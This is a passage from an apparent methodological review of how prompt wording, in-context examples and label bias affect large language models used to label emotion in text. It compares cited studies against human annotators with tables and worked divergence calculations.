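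The team ran the model at a temperature close to zero, so randomness probably explains little of this. But they counted any reply not on the list as "neutral", and a new verb may have led to more such replies without changing how the model read the emotion.

Liu's results are more dramatic, although they concern questions, not emotions. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, that asked a model to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they expect, such as a person, a location or a number. The temperature was zero:

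| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.718 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.392 | 0.756 | 0.578 | 0.097 |

GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question" and its worst began "If someone asks the following question". Elsewhere in the paper, Liu gives a range of 0.61 to 0.90, which doesn't match these figures. The category names are part of the problem. "Entity" and "Description" mean little without a definition, and a model can easily apply undefined categories differently when the surrounding wording changes. Piccolo and colleagues described every category, which, along with two years of progress, may help explain why their systems were steadier.

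On a second task, judging how true 1,200 political statements were, Liu found much less variation and concluded that knowledge-based tasks are more stable than interpretive ones. Liu's measure may exaggerate this difference, because it gives partial credit when two prompts produce neighbouring grades on a scale with labels such as "half true", but counts two different question types as complete disagreement. Emotion labels are like question types in this respect, so the stricter scoring applies to them.

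Liu proposes running several prompts and taking the majority label. Votes over ten prompts reduced the standard deviation of agreement by 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%. Some of the gain in agreement is automatic, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts have five in common on average. The emotion results on Llama 2 are less encouraging, as a majority vote scored 45.72%, better than the plain prompt but worse than five of the six prompts with added knowledge about emotion. Voting cancels errors that vary from prompt to prompt but can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts share, and the model has to label each text once per prompt.

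### The wrapper and the question

Some "prompt variants" in this literature are not rewordings at all. Amin and Schuller (2024), in *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing*, gave GPT-3.5 a range of prompts for detecting sentiment in tweets, toxicity in online comments and sarcasm in news headlines, with 1,000 texts for each. Many of the prompts gave the model a role. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

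| Prompt | Sentiment | Toxicity | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77.9 | 87.9 | 62.2 |
| Expert at the task | 77.2 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| Expert at the task, with strict format rules | 78.4 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Expert at Python programming | 75.6 | 70.5 | 59.5 |
| Confused person who is guessing | 71.3 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Plain request, with step-by-step reasoning | 80.2 | 80.7 | 64.9 |

A model that plays a confused person and answers badly is following its instructions, so that row isn't evidence of instability. The Python row is more worrying, because accuracy fell by 17 points even though programming skill has nothing to do with toxicity. The sarcasm column is odder still, because calling the model an expert added ten points and rules about answer format, which should be harmless, removed nine of them.

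The accuracies cover only the replies that the team could parse. With step-by-step reasoning, they could parse only 89.6% of the sentiment replies, so the apparent gain in accuracy there may come from excluding difficult texts. Amin and Schuller also collected nine answers per text at several temperatures and found that accuracy was generally highest at 0.3 or below.

A prompt consists of a task and a wrapper, meaning the tone, length and phrasing around the task. The task includes whose emotion to label, which categories are available, how they are defined and what to do with a mixed text. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) makes a similar distinction and describes a 2025 experiment by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer that varied only the wrapper. The experiment used 100 wrappers for one task, rating texts for an attribute. The wrappers ranged from 32 words in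 telegraphic style to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. By Hong and colleagues' account, changing the wrapper had very little effect on the correlations between the ratings and the other measurements.

That is reassuring, but a wrapper can change the labels without changing the correlations. If one wrapper raised every anger rating by ten points out of 100, the correlation with any other measure would not change, but the number of texts above a cut-off of 50 could rise a lot. The correlations don't show whether the wrappers had such an effect, so an analyst who turns ratings into categories should check for it.

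In their own experiment, Hong and colleagues at Dimension Labs, a text-analysis company, gave GPT models about 10,000 comments from baseball fans and asked them to predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day. One prompt asked only for the rating. The other told the model to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh good points against bad, and not to lower the rating too much for a single complaint. With GPT-4.1, 67% of predictions were within one point of the fan's rating under the first prompt and 69% under the second.

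Even changing the reasoning procedure thus made little difference on average, and the content of the comments mattered far more. The better configurations were within one point of the fan's rating for 83–86% of purely positive comments, but for only about 42–44% of those that mentioned practical problems such as long queues. Fans often complain about the queue and still rate the day a nine, and no wording of the prompt can recover a judgement that the fan didn't write down. The longer prompt's performance also did not carry over to other models. On GPT-4.1-mini, it did worse than the simple prompt had done on GPT-4.1.

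It can be hard to tell whether a change to a prompt affects only the wrapper or also the question. The second of Piccolo and colleagues' variants asks for the emotional state of the writer, while the third asks which emotion best describes the comment. If a student sarcastically posts "I love morning classes", these two questions may have different right answers. Inconsistent answers should count against a model only if a careful person would have answered both prompts the same way.

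### People also respond to the wording

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared how people and five open models from 2023 and 2024 responded to the same changes in instructions. One task was to choose among 12 emotions and "no-emotion" for short texts, and another was to rate how offensive a comment was. Each task had ten versions of the instructions, and ten people in the United States labelled each text under each version. Nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Each model gave 100 answers per text, with some randomness.

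To compare a changed version with the original, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. These are some of the results for emotion:

| Change to the instructions | People | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" instead of "or" before the last option | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Emotions in a different order | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
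| Label words in capitals | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Misspelt label words | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| A request to be careful | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| A synonym for every label word | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The larger divergences for people don't show that they are less stable than the models. In the first row, "and" replaces "or" in a list, which nobody would read differently, so the divergence of 0.32 must be mostly the ordinary difference between one group of ten people and another. A hundred answers from one model vary much less. The effect of a wording change is therefore how far it raises the divergence above this baseline, and for people only the synonyms clearly raise it.

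Over both tasks, the human figures averaged 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The models averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.14, because some changes did not affect them and others affected them strongly. The largest model was the steadiest. Reordering the emotions affected the smaller models about as much as misspelling them did, but had no detectable effect on people.

The synonyms, such as "grief" for sadness and "monotony" for boredom, had the largest effect on both people and models, which is desirable because the words differ in meaning.

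Li and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare people's pooled answers to each version with their answers to the original. For emotion, the misspellings, the synonyms and the request to be careful made a significant difference. For offensiveness, more of the changes did, including definitions, a seven-point scale, a request for a confidence score and a reversed list of options. The order of options can therefore affect people's answers too, at least when the options form a scale from mild to severe.

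These tests probably count too many differences as significant. They treat every answer as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts and may have tended to choose, say, "anger". With nine tests per task, one result just under the 5% threshold, such as the one for the request to be careful, could easily be due to chance.

The study also supports giving annotators and the model the same instructions, because the models' answers tended to be closer to people's when both had them, particularly when the instructions involved a definition or a different scale. Asking the models to justify their answers also brought them closer to people's on emotion. A repeat of the study should give the original instructions to a second group of annotators. This would measure how much two groups of people differ under the same instructions, just as running a prompt twice measures how much a model's answers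 vary.

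## Adding labelled examples to the prompt

Instructions can't easily convey every convention behind a dataset's labels. The official grouping of GoEmotions, for example, counts a comment that merely agrees with somebody as joy, and few analysts would think to put that in a prompt. They could instead include some labelled comments from which the model could infer the pattern. Piccolo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models learn such conventions, while zero-shot systems apply a general notion of each emotion. If examples in the prompt could also teach a convention, an analyst would get much of the benefit of fine-tuning for a few minutes' work.

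Labelled examples may only show the model what the task is, without teaching it how a particular dataset applies the labels. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify the task as emotion labelling, then labels the new text as it would have done anyway. In task learning, it learns a link between texts and labels that it did not already have. A model that had learned the GoEmotions convention from examples would label "Yes, exactly" as joy, while one that had only recognised the task would probably label it neutral.

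### Giving the examples wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, attached random labels to the examples. The prompt then still shows the categories, the kind of text and the form of the answer, but not which label belongs to which text. A model that learns from the pairing of text and label should do much worse with such a prompt.

One study tested 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. It tested each model with no examples, with 16 correctly labelled examples and with 16 randomly labelled ones. Correct examples generally improved the scores a lot. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. MetaICL, a small model specially trained to use examples, kept 92% of its gain from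 correct examples in classification even when every label was wrong.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the label words with random English words, scores fell 5 to 16 points below those with random labels from the right list, at least in the usual set-up, where the model predicts the label from the text. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.

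Not every result matched the averages. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when all the labels were wrong, and nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts when the labels were random. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that wrong labels did reduce performance in some settings. Random labels are also a lenient test when there are only two categories, because they are right half the time. Flipping the labels, so that every positive example is called negative, is a harsher test. Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, flipped the labels for LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually performed significantly worse as a result.

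Pan and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to model size. Besides correct and random labels, they tested prompts that had no instructions and replaced each category name with an arbitrary symbol, such as a number. A model can do well on these prompts only by learning from the labelled examples. On 16 datasets, scores with random labels stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Scores with symbols rose with both, and the largest models with 32 examples did far better with symbols than with random labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a similar pattern for flipped labels, which small models ignored and large ones followed.

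Even a large model may not pick up every dataset's idea of joy from examples. The tasks in these studies were mostly simple, and Pan and colleagues found much less improvement with size on a harder one, judging whether one sentence implies another. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* also found that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, strengthens a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. Nearly every model an analyst would use for emotion labelling has had this training. The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete while a model is being trained, and that stronger competition went with poorer use of examples.

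### Measuring the pull of the model's own answers

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) studied this question for emotion in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They used 886 English tweets from SemEval-2018, with 11 emotions, and 800 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, with the 27 emotions merged into seven. A text could have any number of labels, including none. The main experiments tested Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, with 5, 15 or 25 randomly chosen examples in each prompt. The team set the temperature to zero and ran each set-up three times with different examples or labels.

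To find out what a model would answer by default, they adapted the random-label test. They took the example texts from the dataset and gave each one the labels of some other text, so that the combinations of emotions stayed realistic but told the model nothing about the text beside them. The answers to this prompt are the model's default answers. Prior pull is then:

prior pull = similarity of few-shot answers to default answers − similarity of few-shot answers to reference labels

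One of their measures of similarity is the Jaccard score, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. Suppose the reference labels for a tweet are *joy* and *love*, and the model answers *joy* and *optimism*, both by default and with correctly labelled examples. The few-shot answer shares one label out of three with the reference, so that score is 1/3. It is identical to the default answer, so that score is 1. The pull is the second score minus the first, 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. If the examples had instead led the model to answer *joy* and *love*, the pull would have been 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. The model's overall pull is the average over all the texts.

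The pull of a model's default answers was mostly positive, even though the examples had the dataset's own labels. It was stronger for the 70-billion version of Llama 2 than for the 13-billion version, and very strong for GPT-3.5. Only the smaller models ever had a negative pull. Adding more examples did not generally weaken the pull. Even with 85 examples chosen for their similarity to the tweet, GPT-3.5's answers were closer to its default answers than to the reference labels.

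Correctly labelled examples also did little to improve accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored about the same with correct labels as with random ones on both datasets. A fine-tuned classifier based on BERT beat all the language models, scoring more than 50% higher on GoEmotions.

Chochlakis and colleagues then replaced the labels in the examples with the model's own default answers and scored the new answers against those defaults instead of the dataset's labels. GPT-3.5's score almost doubled, so it could label emotion fairly consistently when the examples matched its defaults. Adding more examples of this kind did not help the larger models, presumably because the examples added no information.

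Several features of the design could inflate the measured pull. Two people who label the same tweets often disagree, so even a model that had learned the convention perfectly would match the reference labels only moderately, whereas this noise doesn't limit how closely a model can match its own default answers. The BERT classifier's success shows that a model can learn much of the labelling, but not that 25 examples in a prompt are enough to learn it. When the team used plain zero-shot answers as the default instead, these resembled the few-shot answers less, so the measured pull would have been weaker.

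The default answers were not very stable. They changed about as much from run to run as ordinary few-shot answers did, even when only the random labels in the examples changed. They were steadier in larger models, but a default answer depends partly on the prompt, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

Differences in training could also explain part of the trend with size. The two smallest models had no chat training, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did, and instruction tuning affects a model's existing associations. Comparing the two versions of Llama 2 avoids this problem and shows the same trend, but this is only one pair of models.

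In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) added to each example the reasoning that led to its label, but the larger models still gave their default answers.

### Whether majority voting hides the pattern

The examples might fail because their labels follow no rule that a reader could infer. Suppose annotator A always labels sarcastic praise as anger, annotator B always labels it as joy, and annotator C sometimes chooses anger and sometimes joy. The majority label then matches C's, so several of these labels in a prompt will show no pattern, even though A and B are each consistent.

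In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the majority labels in the prompt are replaced with those of one annotator at a time. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on GoEmotions and on Reddit comments labelled for moral concerns such as care and loyalty. Each prompt had 45 examples, or 15 when they included written reasoning. The texts and their order stayed the same when the labels changed.

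The models reproduced the majority labels worse than those of most individual annotators. When the majority vote was ranked alongside the annotators by how well the models reproduced its labels, it came on average at the 22nd percentile. Models also tended to do better for annotators who disagreed with the majority. Of 24 correlations between an annotator's agreement with the majority and the model's performance, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive. The labels of the annotator the models reproduced best gave much higher scores than the majority labels on two of three measures for every model except the larger Llama 2. That is a best case, because the team chose the annotator after seeing the results.

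One annotator of the moral texts followed an unusually clear rule, labelling a comment "authority" whenever it mentioned an authority figure. With that annotator's examples, F1 for "authority" was higher than the default in 11 of 12 set-ups (six models, each with and without written reasoning). For GPT-4o mini without reasoning, it rose from 0.23 to 0.40. The team took this as a sign that models can learn a consistent rule from examples. The evidence is weak, though, because F1 for "equality" also rose in nine of the 12 set-ups, sometimes by more, even though the team had noticed no such rule for that label. The annotator also used "authority" more often than others did, so the models may have learned only to use the label more.

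Majority voting therefore explains part of the failure, but how much is unknown. The results are correlations from only 71 or 100 texts per group of annotators, and the team did not adjust for the number of tests. A large gap between the language models and the fine-tuned classifier remained, which the team attributes partly to the difficulty of the task. An analyst who has each annotator's labels could still try examples labelled by one careful annotator, if the measurement is meant to capture that person's reading.

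### Why examples help on some datasets

Other researchers found large gains from examples, and some of them found that larger models gained more. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models*, put zero, one or three randomly chosen examples of each category in the prompt. They used four categories of IEMOCAP and seven of EmoWOZ, a collection of conversations in which users ask for help with a task. These are the results for the two largest models, in per cent (accuracy on IEMOCAP, and weighted F1 without the neutral category on EmoWOZ):

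| Examples per category | GPT-3.5, IEMOCAP | GPT-4, IEMOCAP | GPT-3.5, EmoWOZ | GPT-4, EmoWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 62.9 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 46.7 | 66.5 |

Adding labelled examples helped three smaller models inconsistently. LLaMA-7B's score on IEMOCAP rose from 41.1 to 52.3, then fell to 42.8. In a separate task, judging from interviews whether people were depressed, adding one example of each category made LLaMA-7B and Llama 3 8B label everyone as not depressed.

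The gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are compatible with the finding that models' priors strongly influence their labels, because the two teams made different comparisons. Feng and colleagues compared correct examples with no examples, so their gain includes the effect of everything the examples convey, such as the answer format and the kind of text. Chochlakis and colleagues compared correct examples with wrongly labelled ones, which isolates the effect of the labels being correct. Randomly labelled examples might have raised GPT-4's accuracy on IEMOCAP almost as much as correct ones did, but Feng and colleagues did not test that.

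Another possible reason for the pattern is that examples help most when the prompt doesn't explain the categories. The EmoWOZ prompt defined every category, such as "dissatisfied", while the IEMOCAP prompt only named them. In this version of IEMOCAP, "happy" also covers lines that annotators had labelled "excited", and a single example could show that.

The similarity between the examples and the text to be labelled matters too. Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested 15 open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each line, they searched the training data for the most similar lines and added those to the prompt with their labels. The prompts already described each emotion. The table shows weighted F1 without and with examples for four of the strongest models. RESD is a collection of Russian speech by actors.

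| Model | IEMOCAP | MELD | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 → 0.662 | 0.578 → 0.518 | 0.234 → 0.420 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.480 → 0.655 | 0.588 → 0.548 | 0.279 → 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.495 → 0.671 | 0.580 → 0.498 | 0.310 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.499 → 0.642 | 0.566 → 0.535 | 0.299 → 0.431 |

In tests by Diatlinko and colleagues, adding examples raised the scores of all 15 models on IEMOCAP and all 11 tested on RESD, but lowered the scores of 10 of the 15 on MELD. They point out that many lines in IEMOCAP resemble one another. Part of the dataset is scripted, and where several pairs of actors performed the same script, the search for similar examples could return the same line the model has to label, with the answer attached. In MELD, the labels rest partly on the actors' faces and voices, so two lines with nearly the same words can have different emotions, and a similar example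 may mislead the model. The team also reported each model's best result over several numbers of examples, which slightly inflates the few-shot scores.

Retrieved examples barely changed the results on BRIGHTER in *OPI-DRO-HEL at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Karaś and Śpiewak, 2025), a competition entry that labelled the English texts with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Macro-F1 was 0.7307 without examples and 0.7356 with the most similar training texts in the prompt, a gap small enough that it could easily be noise. Changing the layout of the few-shot prompt made a larger difference, lowering the score to 0.7159, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it further, to 0.7039. Even without examples, the model beat a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the same data, which scored 0.6915, so it may have had little left to learn about how BRIGHTER's annotators used the labels.

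The benefit also varies with the model and the choice of examples. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), going from one example to several helped GPT-4o mini much more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, though GPT-4o mini's gain on irony was not statistically significant. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that examples generally improved emotion labelling in conversations, but that randomly chosen ones gave inconsistent results. When Shu and colleagues asked models to restore the writer's emotion word, the posts most similar to the text also worked better as examples than a set chosen without regard to similarity.

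### Order, and examples that leave out the answer

Older models were known to be sensitive to the order of the examples, but Diatlinko and colleagues found little of this sensitivity in newer ones. Shuffling the examples usually changed weighted F1 by no more than about one point, and reversing them lowered it by up to 2.5 points. Shuffling the labels among the examples lowered F1 by about 1.5 to 2.3 points, while giving every example a random label lowered it by 15 to 21 points on IEMOCAP and 7 to 9 on MELD.

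They conclude that a coherent label set matters more than the match between each example and its label. Their way of choosing examples suggests another explanation, because lines that resemble the target also tend to share an emotion. If the search returns five angry lines and one sad line, five of the six examples are still labelled "anger" after shuffling, and a model that copies the most common label will give the same answer. Random labels remove that majority. On this reading, the models relied heavily on the labels beside similar texts. Repeating the test with randomly chosen examples would distinguish between the two explanations.

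Copying becomes a problem when the right label is missing from the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Each model saw eight examples that all carried the label "cat", then had to label a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. In a test with four categories, three models got every answer wrong. When the examples carried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those strings and less than 0.2% on "dog".

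Ming Liu also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers favoured the correct answer almost every time, but the upper layers then overrode it. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards left a gap of 40 points. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of Llama when the prompt used the chat format from its training, though 18 points of the gap remained.

None of this evidence concerned emotion, and much larger models may behave differently. But searching for similar examples can easily produce a prompt in which most examples share a label. If a customer writes "Great, another delay", the search may return eight cheerful messages that begin with "Great", all labelled joy. An analyst can guard against this by limiting how many examples share a label and including every category at least once. Covering 27 emotions takes at least 14 examples, even if each has two labels.

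### Checking what the examples contribute

Nobody appears to have measured the pull of prior knowledge in the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The newest models in the work by Chochlakis and colleagues are GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, and more recent studies of labelled examples mostly used open models of modest size. Stronger models may learn a labelling convention from a few examples, as early results on model size suggest, or they may stick more firmly to their own interpretation, as GPT-3.5 did. Consistent labels across prompts don't show which is true, because a model that ignored its examples would also be consistent.

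An analyst can run the random-label test on a few hundred labelled texts that do not appear among the examples. It takes three prompts: one without examples, one with correctly labelled examples, and one with the same examples after shuffling their labels. The examples should be a fixed, varied set, since shuffling the labels of near-identical texts changes little. Here are some invented macro-F1 scores for two datasets:

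| Prompt | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Examples with shuffled labels | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Examples with correct labels | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The total gain is about the same on both datasets. On dataset A, nearly all of it remains when the labels are shuffled, so the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give, and a clearer instruction might do as well. On dataset B, the gain depends on the correct labels, so the model has learned something about how the annotators used the categories. Repeating the test with several sets of examples would show whether a difference of a point or two is real.

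If correct and shuffled labels give the same score and the model still disagrees with the reference labels, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, as GPT-3.5's results with 85 examples suggest. The analyst can instead state the labelling convention in words, for example that "joy" includes agreement and approval, and run the test again. If that also fails and there are enough labelled texts, fine-tuning is the remaining way to teach the model the convention.

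## Finding which emotions the model reports too often or too rarely

Label bias distorts emotion counts because consistent errors towards one emotion add up, whereas random errors partly cancel. An overall F1 score doesn't show which emotions the model reports too often or too rarely, so an analyst has to look at each category separately.

### Comparing how often each label appears

The simplest check is to count how often the model and the annotators use each label on the same texts. Where a study gives only precision and recall, a reader can still work out the ratio of the two counts:

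model's count / reference count = recall / precision

Dividing recall by precision for an emotion shows whether the model reports it too often or too rarely. Both measures have the number of correct answers as their numerator, so it cancels, leaving the number of times the model used the label divided by the number of times it appears in the reference labels. A ratio above 1 means the model overuses the label, and a ratio below 1 means it underuses it. In the worked example of 100 messages, the model had a recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.67 for joy, so it used the label about half as often as the reference labels did.

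Greschner and Klinger (2024), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, found extreme ratios on 300 short German arguments for claims such as "Camels store fat in their hump". Three people read each argument and said whether it evoked an emotion in them and, if so, which of ten it evoked most strongly. The team then had Falcon-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini label the same arguments, using three prompting strategies (no example, one example, and step-by-step reasoning) and three output formats (emotional or not, an emotion from the list, and a freely named emotion). An answer counted as correct if any of the three readers had given it.

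GPT-4o mini found 65% to 75% of the cases of fear, depending on the prompt, but its precision was only 0.10 to 0.14, so it used the label roughly five to seven times as often as the readers did. Falcon overused fear even more under five of the six prompts that asked for a specific emotion. Llama tended to overuse anger, with a recall of 0.43 to 0.65 and a precision below 0.30 under all but one prompt. Greschner and Klinger describe this as a bias towards negative emotions in all three models, but it did not extend to every negative emotion, since GPT-4o mini found only 8% to 23% of the cases of anger. The fear figures are based on very few cases, because the readers chose fear in fewer than 20 of their roughly 900 answers.

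The output format affected the results much more than the prompting strategy, which made little difference. By majority vote, half of the arguments evoked some emotion. When GPT-4o mini had only to decide whether an argument was emotional, it labeled about 18% of them emotional, judging by its precision and recall. When it had to choose from a list of emotions plus "no emotion", it chose an emotion for about 90%. An analyst using this model could thus report that few of these arguments are emotional or that nearly all are, depending on the output format.

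In conversations, models lean towards neutral and positive labels. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, tested eight models on lines from MELD, EmoryNLP, DailyDialog and IEMOCAP. The models agreed with one another on 59% to 69% of lines, and 76% to 86% of those shared answers were neutral or positive. They mostly missed fear and disgust. In MELD, for example, they often labelled disgust as anger or neutral.

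Some of those misses may come from errors in the reference labels. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 lines from each dataset and counted the original label as a fifth vote. Agreement was strong on only 35% of the lines, most of them neutral, while fear and disgust were concentrated among the lines on which the annotators disagreed. If a sitcom line is labeled "fear" because one person read it that way, a model that answers "neutral" may not be underusing fear.

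Because the results for arguments and dialogue were opposite, an analyst can't rely on a general list of the emotions that language models overuse. Which emotions a model reports too often or too rarely depends on the texts, the question and the reference labels, as well as on the model.

### Comparing whole distributions

Counting labels ignores disagreement among the annotators. If two of three people label a message as joy and the third calls it neutral, the majority label is joy, but the full result is two-thirds joy and one-third neutral. A model that answers the same prompt many times also produces a distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Li, Papay and Klinger used to study reworded instructions, compares two such distributions:

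M = (P + Q) / 2

divergence = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q / M)

P is the annotators' share for each category, Q is the model's share, and M is the average of the two. Each sum runs over all the categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose the model always answers "joy" to the message above:

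| | Joy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators (P) | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Model (Q) | 1 | 0 |
| Average (M) | 0.833 | 0.167 |

The annotators' sum is 0.667 × log₂(0.8) + 0.333 × log₂(2), or 0.119. The model's sum is log₂(1.2), or 0.263. The divergence is the average of the two, 0.19, even though the model gives the majority label every time. If it always answered "neutral", the divergence would be 0.46, and if it always answered "anger", it would be 1.

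A divergence is hard to judge without knowing how much people differ from one another. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives such a figure for a task unrelated to emotion. When the researchers split the human annotators into two groups, the groups' labels diverged by 0.35 on average. GPT-5's labels diverged from the human ones by 0.47, and a randomised baseline diverged by 0.69. Most of GPT-5's divergence is therefore what one would expect between two groups of people.

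### Four models and 640,000 answers

The most detailed comparison for emotion is in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people rated each sentence's valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 5. Four models labelled each text ten times at each of four temperatures, for 640,000 answers in total. The GoEmotions prompt listed all 28 labels and told the models to select every one that applied.

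These are the average divergences from the GoEmotions annotators:

| Model | Divergence | On texts with full human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.10 |

The gap on texts with full agreement is more informative, because human disagreement can't explain it. The researchers did not measure the divergence between two groups of annotators, so it is unclear how low a score was possible on the other texts. The fine-tuned classifier may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers drew the comments from the whole dataset and do not mention leaving out those the classifier was trained on.

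The next table shows where the differences lie. Each figure is the model's rate for a category minus the annotators' rate, in percentage points:

| Category | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Annoyance | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Anger | +7.2 | +4.4 | +13.2 | +1.9 |
| Disgust | +3.2 | +2.5 | +12.8 | −0.4 |
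| Amusement | +9.7 | +15.3 | +9.0 | +2.1 |
| Admiration | −1.3 | −2.2 | +13.0 | −0.7 |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |
| All 28 categories added up | +57.0 | +75.5 | +99.6 | +12.2 |

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B overuse disapproval and annoyance and underuse neutral, while Qwen3-8B overuses neutral. The pattern is clear for disapproval but less uniform for the other labels, since Llama barely overused annoyance and Claude underused neutral only slightly. Some models also overused positive emotions, with Claude overusing amusement almost as much as disapproval and Llama overusing admiration.

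Part of the excess may have a simpler cause, which is that some models attach more labels to each comment. The bottom row gives the sum of the team's 28 differences for each model. The annotators' shares add up to 100% for each comment, so this sum would be zero if the models' shares did too. It is between 57 and 100 points for the three models, which means they attached roughly 1.6 to 2 labels to each comment, while Qwen3-8B attached about 1.1. A model that adds "disapproval" beside "annoyance" whenever a comment is critical will overuse disapproval even if it interprets every comment well. An analyst should therefore compare the number of labels per text before concluding that a model detects one emotion too readily. If the annotators usually gave a single label, asking the model for one might remove much of the excess.

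Qwen3-8B's low divergence is also weak evidence that it labels emotion well, because neutral is the most common label in GoEmotions and a model that often answers "neutral" avoids large errors. Similarly, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error on EmoBank, 0.41 on the five-point scale, but its ratings correlated most weakly with people's on all three dimensions. Its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34 compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. A model that gave every sentence the same average rating would make only moderate errors, but its ratings would not distinguish pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones.

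### Whether a model is unsure where people disagree

If a model's answers varied most on the texts that divide people, an analyst could use that variation to pick out ambiguous texts without paying several annotators. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same, 0.92 for the two-to-one split between joy and neutral, and 1.58 if three people choose three different emotions. For each model, the team correlated the entropy of its answers with the entropy of the annotators' labels across the 2,000 comments. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for the fine-tuned classifier, so the models' uncertainty is a poor guide to which texts people would disagree about. Each comment had only three to five annotators, which makes the entropy of their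 labels a rough measure and limits how high any of these correlations could be.

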